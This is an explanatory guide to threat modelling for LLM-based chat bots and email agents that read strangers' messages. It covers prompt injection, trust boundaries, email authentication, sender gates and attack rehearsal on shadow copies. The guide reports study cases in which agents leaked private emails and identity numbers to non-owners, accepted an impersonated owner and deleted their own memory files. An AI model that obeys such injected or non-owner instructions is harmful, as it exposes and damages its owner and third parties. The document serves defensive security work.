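# Threat modelling for chat bots and email agents that read messages from strangers

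## What these agents are and what a threat model records

A chat-platform bot is a program that takes part in conversations on a service such as Discord or Slack, and an email agent is a program that handles the messages in somebody's mailbox. Older, simpler versions include autoresponders, keyword filters and bots that greet new members. Newer ones run on large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. An agent, in this sense, is a language model that software runs in a loop, letting it read data and call tools, which are functions for tasks such as searching a mailbox or deleting a message. The agent's owner is the person or organisation that sets it up and for whom it acts. Many of the messages it reads come from outsiders, people who can send it text but have no authority over it.

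A threat model is a written account of who could harm a system, how, and with what result. *Threat Modeling*, a set of lecture slides from Montana State University, defines a threat as a potential danger to the software, a vulnerability as a defect with security consequences, and an attack as an attempt to damage the software or get into it. By these definitions, threats exist even where there are no vulnerabilities, so a threat model is worth writing before anyone has found a bug.

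Two invented systems serve as examples. The Inbox Agent reads and searches the shared mailbox of a small firm that hires out stage lighting, and it drafts and sends replies. The Server Bot operates in a public server with 5,000 members on Discord, a chat service where people can set up communities that anyone can join. The bot answers when a member mentions it by name, searches the server's history, and can delete messages. Neither system can move money or run code, so an owner might well think that neither needs a threat model.

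### One email through the Inbox Agent

A school secretary whom nobody at the firm knows writes to ask whether six spotlights are free on 14 November. An employee told the Inbox Agent that morning to deal with new enquiries.

First, the software assembles the context, which is all the text the model gets at one step. At this point it contains the owner's standing instructions (called the system prompt), the employee's request and a description of each tool, but no email. The model outputs a short structured request naming a tool and its arguments, in this case a search for unread messages. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, describes this arrangement as a contract in which the model only emits the request, the developer's code carries it out, and the result goes back into the conversation.

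The firm's software logs in to the mail server with the firm's credentials, fetches the secretary's email and adds it to the end of the context. Then it sends the model the whole context, including the text it sent before. In Anthropic's format, the email is in a block marked as a tool result, inside a message of the "user" type, the same type that carried the employee's request.

With her question in the context, the model emits another search call, for bookings around 14 November. The software runs the search and adds two older emails from other customers to the context. On the next pass, the model emits a call to the sending tool, with the secretary's address and a short message telling her the lights are free. The software sends the message. The model's next output contains no tool call, so the loop stops.

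Wu, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, a study of attacks on email agents in actual use, give this a compact notation. Slightly simplified, the context at step *t* is

C(t) = ⟨P, I, M(t), Ω⟩

where P is the system prompt, I the user's current instruction, M(t) the mailbox content that has reached the model by that step, and Ω the set of tools. From this the model selects either a mailbox operation or a safe fallback, meaning a refusal or a plain text answer. In the secretary's case M was empty at the start, then held her email, then held her email and two bookings. P, I and Ω never changed. Everything the agent did differently from one step to the next, it did because M had changed. An agent for which that were not true would be no use to the firm. But strangers write M.

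### Prompt injection and the trust boundary

Suppose the secretary's email had contained one more sentence, addressed to the agent, asking for copies of other customers' bookings. That sentence would have reached the model in the same way as the rest of the email. If the model had complied, nothing in the software would have looked wrong, because the search and the reply would both have been valid. Prompt injection is text that makes a model act against the wishes of those it works for. It is direct if the attacker sends it to the model as a request, and indirect if it appears in content that the model reads.

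Published definitions of prompt injection differ in which cases they cover. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls an attack direct injection when the attacker is the system's primary user, and indirect injection when a third party tampers with material the system takes in. In the indirect case, the primary user is often the victim. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses the term only for attacks by third parties, which excludes direct injection. OWASP, a body that publishes lists of common software risks, has a broader definition in *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* that includes even a user's accidental input.

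NIST's division fits the two systems best, though "primary user" has to be applied carefully. A member who mentions the Server Bot is briefly its user but still an outsider, because the bot works for whoever runs the server. The injection is direct if that member tries to talk the bot into deleting a rival's messages, and indirect if the member leaves a message in a channel for the bot to find in a later search. Nearly all injection against the Inbox Agent is indirect, but it is hard to distinguish from legitimate requests, because the firm wants the agent to act on what honest customers ask for by email. A rule to ignore all requests from strangers would have left the secretary without an answer.

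The trust boundary is the line that matters for security. In ordinary software, it separates areas with different levels of trust, such as the public internet and a private network, as Tufts University explains in its introduction to threat modelling. Calls that cross it often need a check on who is calling and what they may do. For an agent, the boundary separates text that may direct it from text that may only inform it. The secretary's email may tell the Inbox Agent that she wants six spotlights, but it may not direct the agent to open other people's bookings. Both kinds of text sit in the same context, with no network interface or login between them. David C, who directs platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the centre in December 2025, that current models "simply do not enforce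 a security boundary" between instructions and data.

### Two early cases

Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* on 12 September 2022. The day before, the data researcher Riley Goodside had shown that text submitted for translation could make GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model, print something other than the translation. Developers built their prompts by joining strings together, so a stranger's text could continue the developer's instructions.

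Within days, people used the trick on a live bot, a Twitter account that the jobs site Remoteli.io ran on GPT-3 to reply to people with cheerful generalities about remote work. Their public tweets got it to repeat nonsense, recite its own instructions and, in one reply, threaten to overthrow the president if he did not support remote work. According to Ars Technica's *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered “prompt injection” hack* (2022), hundreds of people joined in and the bot shut down. Willison says the bot answered any mention of remote work, while Ars Technica says it answered only tweets directed to it. Anyone writing a threat model would have to settle this, because a bot that reacts to a keyword also reads text from people who have never heard of it. Neither account describes the bot as able to do anything except post replies, so the damage was limited to embarrassment.

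The pranksters were talking to the model themselves. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) studied attacks in which someone other than the user writes the text, and introduced the term indirect prompt injection for them. They built a mock assistant on OpenAI's models, with tools for search, email, an address book and memory. They also attacked Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, by hiding instructions in the web page that the user had open. Both assistants followed instructions that the user had not written. Bing Chat would end a session when a user typed in a known trick for getting round its restrictions, but it followed the same kind of text when it came from a web page.

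That paper's evidence on email is thinner than its fame suggests. Every email demonstration used the mock assistant and mail that the researchers had prepared. The paper gives worked examples but doesn't report how often attempts failed. It shows that the attack was possible on the models of early 2023, but not how often it works on deployed agents.

### Why a mailbox and a chat server share an attack surface

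An attack surface is the set of points at which an attacker can get at a system. Email and Discord look quite different as software, and the case for treating them together rests on four premises:

1. Outsiders can send the agent text cheaply and without an invitation.
2. The agent has to read that text to be useful.
3. The model receives the text in the same stream as its instructions.
4. The agent acts with its owner's permissions.

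Any of the four can fail, but if all of them hold, a stranger who can send a message has some chance of directing powers that the owner never gave to strangers.

The easiest assumption to accept is that a stranger can send the agent text uninvited and with little effort. Wu and colleagues assume an attacker who knows only the victim's email address. On a public Discord server, an attacker needs only an account and a click to join. A mailbox that accepts mail only from a fixed list of suppliers is different, as is a private server for twelve colleagues. An owner who can restrict access in this way removes most of the problem, though how far a sender's name proves the sender's identity is a separate question.

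These agents generally have to read what strangers send, but how much they have to read depends on the design. The Inbox Agent cannot answer new customers without opening their mail. The Server Bot could answer most questions from a page of rules that the moderators wrote, but its owner chose to let it search 5,000 people's old messages because that improves the answers. Agents also differ in how much freedom their instructions give them. OpenAI warns users against instructions as broad as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because they make it easier for hidden text to mislead the model. An instruction such as "Tell customers whether the lights are free" gives the agent much less freedom.

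NIST traces many of the security weaknesses of language-model applications to this single stream. It compares the problem to the flaw behind SQL injection, an old attack in which a visitor types database commands into a web form and a badly written program runs them. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Willison hoped in 2022 for an equivalent in language models, but by April 2023 he had added a note calling it extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current designs. David C thinks the comparison does harm because it leads experienced web developers to expect a similar fix. He argues that inside the model there is only ever the next token to predict, a token being a small unit of text.

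A model can often tell an order from a quotation, because developers label outside content and train models to give it less weight. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) states that most of the attacks on ChatGPT that the company knows of fail because training leads the model to refuse. This is a vendor's account of its own product, without figures, and it cannot cover attacks that nobody noticed. The same post reproduces an attack email, reported by outside researchers in 2025 and disguised as routine office correspondence, that worked in half of the tests with one particular user request. Models have become better at separating instructions from data since 2022, but they still don't do it as reliably as parameterised database queries, the cure for SQL injection.

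When the Inbox Agent searches the mailbox, the mail server receives the firm's credentials and cannot detect whose sentence prompted the search. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy: it has privileges, and someone without them gets it to use them. David C calls language models "inherently confusable". The owner still decides what the agent may do, and Wu and colleagues treat those permissions as the upper limit on the harm. David C passes on a strict rule, from an exchange between Willison and the developer Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to a party's level while it processes that party's text. But the permissions that make an agent worth attacking are largely the ones it needs for its job. Under this rule, the Inbox Agent would have lost its mailbox search when it opened the secretary's email, and could not have checked the bookings for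 her.

Of the four, the single stream is the only one an owner cannot change. The owner can narrow the other three, though doing so makes the agent somewhat less useful. OpenAI's post compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds on an employer's behalf and hears all day from people who may be lying. Employers deal with this by capping refunds as well as training staff.

### A message and a planted web page

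Much of the public discussion of prompt injection concerns browsers. Fortune (2025), reporting on OpenAI's Atlas browser, describes commands in a web page that are invisible to a human reader and tell an agent to share the user's emails. It also quotes OpenAI's view that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". Agents that read messages from strangers have the same weakness, but the attack reaches them differently. Greshake and colleagues call the web page a passive method, because the text stays on the page until an agent retrieves it. The attacker has to get the page in front of the right agent, perhaps by pushing it up the search rankings or by choosing a site that the target is likely to visit. Email is their example of an active method, because the attacker sends the text directly to a chosen victim.

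This gives the sender of a message two advantages over the owner of a planted page: the sender can choose the target and knows roughly when the text will arrive. However, a single planted page can reach any number of visitors.

How the agent is used can weaken this contrast. A message is active only if its arrival leads the agent to read it, as when someone mentions the Server Bot or when the Inbox Agent works through the morning's new mail. If an employee uses the Inbox Agent only to look up old invoices, the agent won't read a hostile email until a search happens to match it, much as with a web page. The same is true of an old post in a Discord channel. An attacker can also combine the two methods if the agent can follow links, by sending a short message that points it to a page with more text.

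### The rows of the threat model

The two-paragraph threat model in Wu and colleagues' paper is a good template. The attacker knows an address and controls the content of the emails sent to it. The attacker has not broken into the victim's device, account or mail server, and cannot alter the system prompt, the user's request or the agent's software. Only the agent's permissions limit the harm. These statements are worth writing down because each could be false of a given system, whereas "Hackers might misuse the bot" is true of almost any system.

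A fuller record needs seven rows. The first lists the assets, and NIST's list of attackers' aims is a useful check on it because most people think only of leaked secrets. Attackers may aim to violate privacy, to compromise integrity, as when the Server Bot deletes posts that broke no rule, or to reduce availability, as when it is too busy with a pointless task to answer anyone. NIST also lists misuse, which for a public bot may just mean that strangers get it to write what its maker forbids, under the server's name and at the owner's expense.

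The row for who can write covers all user-generated content, including files and display names as well as messages. For the attacker's powers, NIST distinguishes query access (the attacker can send requests to the model) from resource control (the attacker can change material that the model will read). A member of the Discord server has both. Someone who emails the firm has at least resource control, and something close to query access if the agent replies automatically. NIST's scheme also includes control over the model's training data or internal parameters, but sending messages does not give an attacker that control.

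Mechanism and harm need separate rows because a model may follow a stranger's instruction but have no tool that can do damage with it. UT Austin's *Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta*, a set of teaching slides, draws this distinction by pairing each untrusted source of text with a dangerous "sink", an action that can change or disclose something. Likelihood comes after both, since it depends on what an attacker would gain and how often the attempt works. Defences come last, and each entry should name the earlier row it changes.

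| Row | What to record | Inbox Agent | Server Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | What the owner and others stand to lose | | |
| Who can write | Everyone whose text can reach the context | | |
| Attacker's powers | What the attacker knows, controls, sees and can repeat | | |
| Mechanism | How the text changes the agent's next action | | |
| Harm | What the agent's tools then disclose, send or delete | | |
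| Likelihood | Who would bother, and how often it would work | | |
| Defences | Which measure changes which row, and what remains | | |

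## List everyone whose text reaches the agent

In both running systems, text reaches the agent from more people than those who send it messages. While answering the school secretary, the Inbox Agent read two older bookings from customers who had not contacted the firm that day, so whatever those customers had typed was also in its context.

Starting from the context and working outwards is safer. The owner lists every tool whose output the software adds to the context, then the fields in that output, then the people who could have typed each field. For the Inbox Agent, this means listing every part of an email, including the parts a reader never sees, and for the Server Bot, doing the same with a Discord search result.

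| Field | Who controls the text | What an owner may overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Email display name | The sender | It can be an employee's name, or a whole sentence |
| Email subject and body | The sender | A search can return emails that no person has opened |
| Hidden HTML | The sender | White text on a white background is invisible to people but not to software |
| Email attachment | The sender, or whoever made the file | The file name is text as well |
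| Quoted thread | The latest sender | The sender can edit or invent the earlier messages |
| Calendar invitation | The organiser | Its title, place and notes are all free text |
| Chat message | Any member who can post | It stays searchable after its author has left |
| Chat display name | The account holder | It may appear beside every message in a search result |
| Shared file in a chat | The uploader, or whoever made the file | The uploader may never have read it |
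| Link preview | Whoever runs the linked page | That person need not be a member |
| Another bot's post | Whoever supplies that bot's text | A bot that reposts headlines brings in text from outside the server |

The software that passes messages to the model determines which of these fields the model receives. Some mail programs reduce an HTML message to its visible text, while others pass along everything. To find out which fields get through, the owner can send a test email with a different harmless word in each one (the file name, the white text, the notes of an invitation) and then check the log of what the software sent to the model. Each field whose word appears in the log belongs on the list.

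Quoted threads are easy to trust too much. A stranger can email the lighting firm and include an invented earlier exchange in which the manager appears to promise half price. The quotation is just text in the stranger's email, but it looks the same as a real one. The Inbox Agent could check by searching the sent mail for the manager's original.

### Open mailboxes, public servers and closed workspaces

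An open mailbox has the most possible writers, because anyone who learns the address can send it a message. Blocking a sender does little if they can create another address. Email is also private, so the agent may be the only reader of a hostile message.

A public server has a membership list, but it restricts access less than it seems to, because the server has 5,000 members and anyone can join. Moderators can ban an account, and other members can see and report its posts. The Server Bot's search weakens this protection because it can retrieve a years-old post that nobody is looking at any more.

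In a closed workspace, such as a company's Slack, the owner can name every member. But members also share files and links from elsewhere, so some of the text comes from people outside the workspace. OpenClaw is an open-source program that connects a language model to chat services, memory and tools. Its *Access control and allowlists* recommends judging a room by who belongs to it rather than by the type of channel. It treats letting any member use the agent as normal in a private room of trusted people, and keeps stricter checks for rooms that strangers can join.

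### Two ways an outsider reaches the Server Bot

For the Server Bot, direct and indirect injection differ in what the software can check. Suppose a member called Kit wants a rival's posts removed. Kit can ask the bot to delete them, or post a message worded to influence the bot and wait for a moderator to ask it to clean up the channel.

When Kit asks for a deletion directly, Discord identifies the account that made the request, so a few lines of code can refuse anyone who isn't a moderator. During the clean-up, the same check passes because a moderator made the request. The model then reads Kit's text while carrying out a task with a moderator's authority.

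OpenClaw has separate settings for "trigger authorization", which controls who can start the agent, and "context visibility", which controls which quoted, forwarded or historical text reaches the model along with a request. By default, the lists of permitted senders restrict only who can start the agent, according to OpenClaw's *Groups*. Text from someone who isn't allowed to use the agent can therefore still end up in its context.

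*Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of the same program, distinguishes attackers in a similar way. Its "external content attacker" has no direct access to the system and works only through material such as web pages and files. Its "malicious tenant" is an authorised user of a shared system who tries to break out of an isolated part of it. Kit is close to the external content attacker during the moderator's clean-up. The tenant profile fits Kit's direct request less well, because the Server Bot's members all use one bot with one set of tools and have no isolated parts to break out of.

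OpenClaw's *Security trust model* states that everyone who can message an agent with tools shares the authority its owner gave it. The developers do not support sharing one agent among people who distrust each other, and they recommend separate installations. By that standard, a bot that can delete messages should not be open to 5,000 strangers. An owner who runs one anyway should record all 5,000 as able to request a deletion until a check in the software prevents it.

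An agent's private messages can also put text from different people in the same context. By default, OpenClaw puts all direct messages to an agent into one continuing session, which suits a personal assistant with a single user. If several people can message the agent, one person's message may still be in the context when the agent answers another, so the developers recommend a separate session for each sender. Hermes, an agent from Nous Research, keeps a separate history for each user of a shared Discord channel unless its owner changes the setting.

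### What email authentication proves

A list of writers is of limited use if anyone can impersonate someone on it. The security company Bitsight explains that every email carries two "from" addresses. Mail servers use the envelope address for routing, while the header address names the author and is the one people see. The two usually match, but basic email does not require them to.

SPF (Sender Policy Framework) checks the envelope. The owner of a domain (the part of an address after the @ sign) publishes a list of servers allowed to send its mail, and the receiving server checks whether the sending server is on that list. A pass proves that the owner of the envelope domain authorised the server.

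With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sender's system signs the body and selected headers with a private key, and the receiver checks the signature against a public key that the signing domain publishes. A pass proves that somebody with that domain's key signed the message and that nobody has altered the signed parts since.

Neither check requires the domain it has verified to match the address that the reader sees, a gap that the anonymous guide *Email Domain Spoofing & DMARC* points out. An attacker could pass both with a domain of their own and put the lamp supplier's address in the visible header. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) closes this gap by adding a comparison. With S as the domain that SPF checked, D as the domain that signed under DKIM, and F as the domain in the visible address, a message passes DMARC if

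(SPF passes and S matches F) or (DKIM passes and D matches F)

Under the looser of two matching rules, S or D may be a different subdomain of the same organisation's domain. The domain's owner can also publish a preference for how receivers should handle mail that fails. *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (2026), the official standard as revised in May 2026 by the IETF, the internet's main standards body, describes this preference as information that receivers can use in deciding how to handle mail. Receivers do not have to reject mail that fails, so it may still reach the Inbox Agent.

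Here is how the checks would turn out for four emails that seem to come from the firm's lamp supplier, assuming that the supplier uses all three and that the attacker has set up the sending domain properly:

| What the attacker does | SPF | DKIM | DMARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sends from an unrelated domain but shows the supplier's address | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Registers a domain that looks like the supplier's | Pass | Pass | Pass |
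| Uses the supplier's name as the display name on a webmail account | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Logs in to the supplier's real mailbox | Pass | Pass | Pass |

DMARC stops only emails that forge the supplier's exact address. The IETF's *DMARCbis* (2024), a draft of the revised standard, states that the protocol does not address lookalike domains or misuse of the display name. The finished standard, *RFC 9989 DMARC* (Herr and Levine, 2026), includes a section on display name attacks in its security considerations. Legitimate email can also fail SPF when it is forwarded, because the forwarding server is not on the original domain's list.

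How much authentication helps the Inbox Agent depends largely on whether familiar senders get anything that strangers don't. The school secretary's email may pass all three checks, but so may an email from an attacker who registered a domain that morning. If the agent treats both as enquiries from the public, authentication adds little. It adds much more if the agent would send the lamp supplier a price list or follow the manager's instructions, because those privileges give someone a reason to forge an address.

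A contact form on the firm's website can make a stranger's text look internal. When a stranger submits the form, the web server emails the text to the shared mailbox from the firm's own domain. All three checks can correctly pass because the firm's server did send the email. But the stranger wrote the enquiry, and should be recorded as its author in the list of writers.

### Fixed IDs and display names

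A chat platform has better evidence of who wrote a message than a mail server does, because every writer has to log in. Discord gives each account an ID number that stays the same when the holder changes the display name. Display names are free text, and two accounts can have the same one.

Software that relies on the wrong identifier can let strangers in. OSV's *CVE-2026-53849* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, reports that OpenClaw versions before 2026.5.7 checked Discord users against the owner's list of permitted senders by display name. Anyone with a Discord account could change their display name to match one on the list and get access intended for another person. The database entry rates the flaw's severity at 8.6 out of 10. OpenClaw's *Discord access control* now recommends stable IDs. Name matching is off by default, and the setting that enables it has a name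 beginning with "dangerously".

A fixed ID proves only which account posted, so someone who has stolen the owner's login will post under the owner's ID. The ID is useful only if the software or the model checks it.

### Agents of Chaos

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, tested what agents do when people other than their owners, whom the paper calls "non-owners", write to them. In early 2026 they ran six agents on OpenClaw, each on its own virtual machine with access to Discord, email, stored files and a command line. Four of the agents (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, and two (Doug and Mira) used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents, often trying to make them misbehave.

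The agents Doug and Mira readily obeyed a researcher who did not own them. They listed directories, created and transferred files and ran commands, even when the work did not serve their owner's purposes. When another researcher asked Doug to arrange a meeting with its owner, Doug refused the request as suspicious but still revealed the owner's private email address.

Ash gave away much more. A researcher accused it of a breach of privacy, said time was short and asked for a table of every email since the previous day. Ash returned 124 records with senders and subjects, most of them unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine emails.

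In the disclosure case, Jarvis managed an invented owner's mailbox, where the researchers had planted a Social Security number, a bank account number and medical details. Jarvis refused a direct request for the Social Security number. A non-owner then introduced himself, cited a made-up project and a deadline, and asked for a list of recent emails, then for their contents. Jarvis sent him the emails with the numbers still in them.

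A researcher tried to impersonate Ash's owner, Chris, by changing their Discord display name to "Chris". The attempt failed in the channel where Ash had already refused the researcher's requests, because Ash noticed that the user ID had not changed. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash had no record there of the earlier conversation and accepted the name and the tone of the messages as proof of identity. When instructed, Ash deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and character. The researcher could also change Ash's name and reassign administrative access.

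The ID would have exposed the impostor in the private channel too. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's fixed ID in the agent's standing instructions so it is available in every channel. For the Server Bot, it would be stronger to compare the sender's ID with the owner's in ordinary code before the model receives the message, because persuasive wording can't change the result.

Many other attempts failed. One researcher tried to get an agent to spread hostile instructions to other agents, first with encoded text and then with words inside an image, and the agent refused both times. More than 14 variations on fake administrator tags also failed. Jarvis refused to alter the stored emails it had been willing to hand over, and another agent refused to send an email with a forged sender address. A researcher wrote to Doug and Mira from his own email address, claiming to be their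 owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents rejected his claim.

Shapira and colleagues are not impressed by that last refusal. The agents checked the story by messaging the owner's Discord account, and accepted the reply that the owner still controlled it. A thief who had stolen the account would have given the same answer. Doug and Mira had a good identifier, but they could check it only through the account in question.

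In these cases, the agents did well when a request looked like an attack, but badly when it looked like ordinary work and came from someone with no right to ask for it. This is a serious weakness for an email agent, because most requests from strangers look like ordinary work.

The study doesn't show how often any of this would happen. It did not set out to estimate failure rates, and it doesn't document every unsuccessful attempt. Several researchers tried to impersonate the owner and failed before one succeeded. The trick worked again later, when a researcher posing as Chris had Ash email a false accusation to its contacts, so the first success was not a single accident. But the paper doesn't include the number of failed attempts, so the success rate is unknown.

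Caution is also needed in applying the results because the agents had far more power than either running system, including unrestricted command lines, and had already greeted some of the researchers by email. The impersonation and the two large disclosures all involved agents that used Kimi K2.5, but nobody tested both models with the same requests under the same conditions, so this doesn't show that Claude would have refused. The cases do show that non-owners with a plausible story belong on the list of writers, whether or not the owner intended the agent to work for them.

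### Sender gates

A sender gate is software that checks who sent a message before the model can act on it. OpenClaw's developers put sender gates first, ahead of limits on tools and well ahead of reliance on the model's judgement. They write that most failures come down to "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked", which fairly describes what happened to Ash and Jarvis.

The software has four policies for direct messages. Under pairing, the default, it sends an unknown sender an eight-character code and does not process the message until the owner approves the sender. The allowlist policy admits senders the owner has listed and blocks everyone else without offering a code. The open policy admits anyone, but only if the owner has also added a wildcard to the allowlist, which makes it hard to choose by accident. The disabled policy ignores all direct messages.

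As OpenClaw's *Pairing* explains, a pairing code expires after an hour, and only three requests can wait at once on each channel account. The software ignores any further request until one expires or the owner approves one. This limit spares the owner a flood of requests, but it creates a small weakness, because three hostile accounts could hold up everybody else by continually renewing theirs.

In a group, OpenClaw checks whether the owner allows group messages, then whether the group is on the list of permitted groups, and then whether the message mentions the agent. On Discord, the owner can also restrict use to particular accounts or roles. If a message in a permitted group doesn't mention the agent, the software keeps it as context, and the model may receive it when someone else mentions the agent later. Requiring a mention makes the agent act less often, but everyone in the channel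 stays on the list of writers.

A bug in a gate can also let in people it should block. OpenClaw is designed to keep approval for direct messages separate from permission to use the agent in a group. In version 2026.2.25, this separation failed on one channel, the BlueBubbles bridge to Apple's iMessage. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-32006* (2026), a sender approved only for direct messages could pass a group's sender check. The advisory calls this a limited inconsistency under OpenClaw's trust model, which is reasonable, but the owner of an affected group would have had an incomplete list of who could use the agent there.

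The two running systems can make only partial use of gates. If the Inbox Agent held every message from an unknown sender for approval, an employee would have to look at each new enquiry first, which is much of the work the firm wanted to hand over. The Server Bot already answers only when somebody mentions it. Its owner could also accept deletion requests only from accounts with the moderator role, while letting all members ask questions. That would block Kit's direct request, but the post Kit planted would still work.

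### Hostile text from approved senders

An employee at the lighting firm receives a strange email at a personal address and forwards it to the shared mailbox, asking the Inbox Agent whether it looks genuine. The employee is on every list of approved senders, and the forwarded email may pass every authentication check. But by trying to be careful, the employee has given the model an attacker's text in the same message as a request from someone the agent works for.

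The same thing happens when a trusted customer attaches a file that somebody else wrote, or when a moderator pastes a link. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* states, "The content itself is a threat surface, not just the sender." The developers apply this even to an agent that only its owner can message. They also treat automated deliveries from systems the owner controls as untrusted, including those from the firm's contact form. An attacker may control an approved account, and another company's email agent may pass on text that somebody planted in it.

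OpenClaw lets owners restrict context visibility so that history, quotes and forwarded text reach the model only if they come from permitted senders. A second option also lets through a message that the user has explicitly quoted. If the stricter setting limited the Server Bot to moderators' posts, its search of a public server's history would lose most of its value. Results of searches the model requests may reach it by a different route from quoted and recent messages, so the owner should test whether the filter applies to them.

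For both systems, the record has to separate the people who can ask the agent for something from those whose text it may meet on someone else's behalf:

| Row | Inbox Agent | Server Bot |
|---|---|---|
| Who can write: requests | Employees; anyone with the address, for ordinary enquiries | All 5,000 members, by mentioning the bot, including for deletions until the software checks roles |
| Who can write: text the agent reads for someone else | Past and present correspondents; authors of attachments, forwarded mail and invitations; visitors who use the contact form | Anyone whose posts remain in the history; authors of shared files and linked pages; anyone who supplies text to another bot |
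| Evidence of who they are | DMARC links the visible address to a domain; the display name and quoted text prove nothing | The user ID identifies the account; the display name proves nothing |

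## Decide what the attacker knows, how often they can try and what they see

The next row of the threat model describes what the attacker knows about the agent, what they control, how much of the result they see and how often they can try again. An attacker who gets one attempt and can't see the result may pose a negligible risk, but one who starts from the same message and gets a hundred attempts, with an answer to each, may pose a serious one.

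### The usual attacker

The usual attacker is the outsider Wu and colleagues describe, who knows an address and controls only the content of messages. On a chat platform, the attacker joins a channel that the bot reads instead of needing an address. The attacker has no access to the model's weights (the numbers learned in training), the system prompt or the owner's accounts. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, 2026) makes much the same assumptions about attackers on Slack, Discord and Telegram, and adds that they know how to write prompts and how such agents generally work.

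*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who sends a single email. The attacker knows that software will process the message and can guess roughly how that software works, but doesn't know which model it uses, what notes it has stored or what rules its owner has added. The attacker also doesn't know when the agent will read the email or what its user will have asked for. An email written to exploit a request for a summary may instead reach the Inbox Agent during a search for old invoices.

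Owners are safer assuming that the attacker knows the whole design except for passwords and keys, as cryptographers have long done with ciphers. The Server Bot may describe its tools to any member who asks, and the Remoteli.io bot recited its instructions to strangers in 2022.

### Attackers who need a separate threat model

Some attackers can do more than send messages. Someone who poisons a model's training data can plant a behaviour in the model before the owner uses it, and the message that later triggers the behaviour may look harmless. Someone who alters a tool, or the tool description that the model reads, is writing in a part of the context that the owner assumes is safe. A thief with an employee's password can give the Inbox Agent orders as that employee, or read the mailbox directly. If the owner is hostile, the people at risk are the customers or members who write to the agent.

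Each of these needs its own threat model because the remedies differ. Checking incoming mail won't repair a poisoned model, and a stolen password is a problem for login security. Putting them all in one row also makes it easy to give up on defending against the ordinary attacker, since no way of handling incoming messages will stop someone who already has the manager's password.

### Blind and interactive attacks

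In a blind attack, the sender sees no response from the agent, so cannot adjust the message. In an interactive attack, the sender sees what the agent does and can change the message and try again. An attacker who does this is called adaptive.

Attacks on the Server Bot are usually interactive. Kit, the member who wants a rival's posts removed, can ask the bot what it can do, request a deletion, read the refusal and reword the request to get round the reason given. Planting a post for the bot to find is slower, because nothing happens until a moderator asks for a clean-up, but Kit can still see which posts have disappeared afterwards.

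An email agent may not reply to the attacker. In early 2026, Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to extract a file of secrets from Fiu, an OpenClaw agent that read email. According to the challenge's website, hackmyclaw (2026), Fiu checked its mail every three hours and would not reply to failed attempts. A public log showed who had written and when, but not how the agent had responded. An entrant who heard nothing could not tell whether the model had rejected the attack, misunderstood it or skipped the email.

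In *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*, Irarrázaval (2026) writes that with unlimited credits he would have had the agent, Fiu, answer everyone, because every reply gives the attacker information. He considers a patient attacker who exchanges 20 emails with the agent more dangerous than one who sends 20 variations at once.

The Inbox Agent answers enquiries, so an attacker could begin with an ordinary question about spotlights. The reply would show how quickly the agent works, how it writes and that it can look up bookings. An out-of-office message shows that an email arrived, while a bounce, the notice a mail server sends when it can't deliver a message, usually shows that it didn't. An attacker can also include a link that appears in no other email and watch the web server's log for a request. Virus scanners open links too, so a request doesn't prove that the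 agent followed the link, but a series of requests may reveal when the agent runs.

Whether an attacker can see that an attack has worked depends on the attack's goal. When Wu and colleagues tested whether email agents would forward private mail, they looked for it in the attacker's inbox. To check for deletions, they had to inspect the victim's mailbox, which a real attacker cannot do. An attacker who wants the lighting firm's customer list will therefore know when to stop, but one who wants a booking deleted may never find out whether the attempt worked.

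### Rehearsing on a copy

An attacker who gets no feedback from the real agent can get it from a copy. Anyone can install OpenClaw, connect it to a test mailbox of invented mail and send it trial attacks. On their own machine, the attacker can read the entire context, follow every tool call and see where an attempt failed. They might rewrite the email a thousand times before sending the firm one message, so the firm's rate limit would count only one attempt.

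Zhang and colleagues automated this process. They built a "shadow agent", a local stand-in that retrieved email, kept memories and replied to a user. They scored trial emails by their effects on this agent and used the scores to train a model to write attack emails. They also varied the agent's configuration so that the emails would not depend on a single setup. The trained model writes an email without any contact with the victim. In most of the tests on OpenClaw, one such email was enough to plant a false memory.

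An attacker's copy is rarely exact, and attacks that work on it don't always work on the real system. Wu and colleagues tested three existing methods that refine an attack offline before sending it. PAIR and TAP, which revise readable text using feedback from language models, succeeded in 26% and 33% of trials, compared with 5% to 8% for simple templates. GCG, which uses a model's internal calculations to search for effective strings of tokens, succeeded in only 5%. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) released 95 attacks that worked on Alibaba's Qwen models but did not transfer to any closed-source model. Attackers who don't know which model the firm uses must guess, or find wording that works on several.

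### The arithmetic of repeated tries

An attack's success rate is the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, and that the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next. All n tries fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the probability of at least one success is

P(n) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

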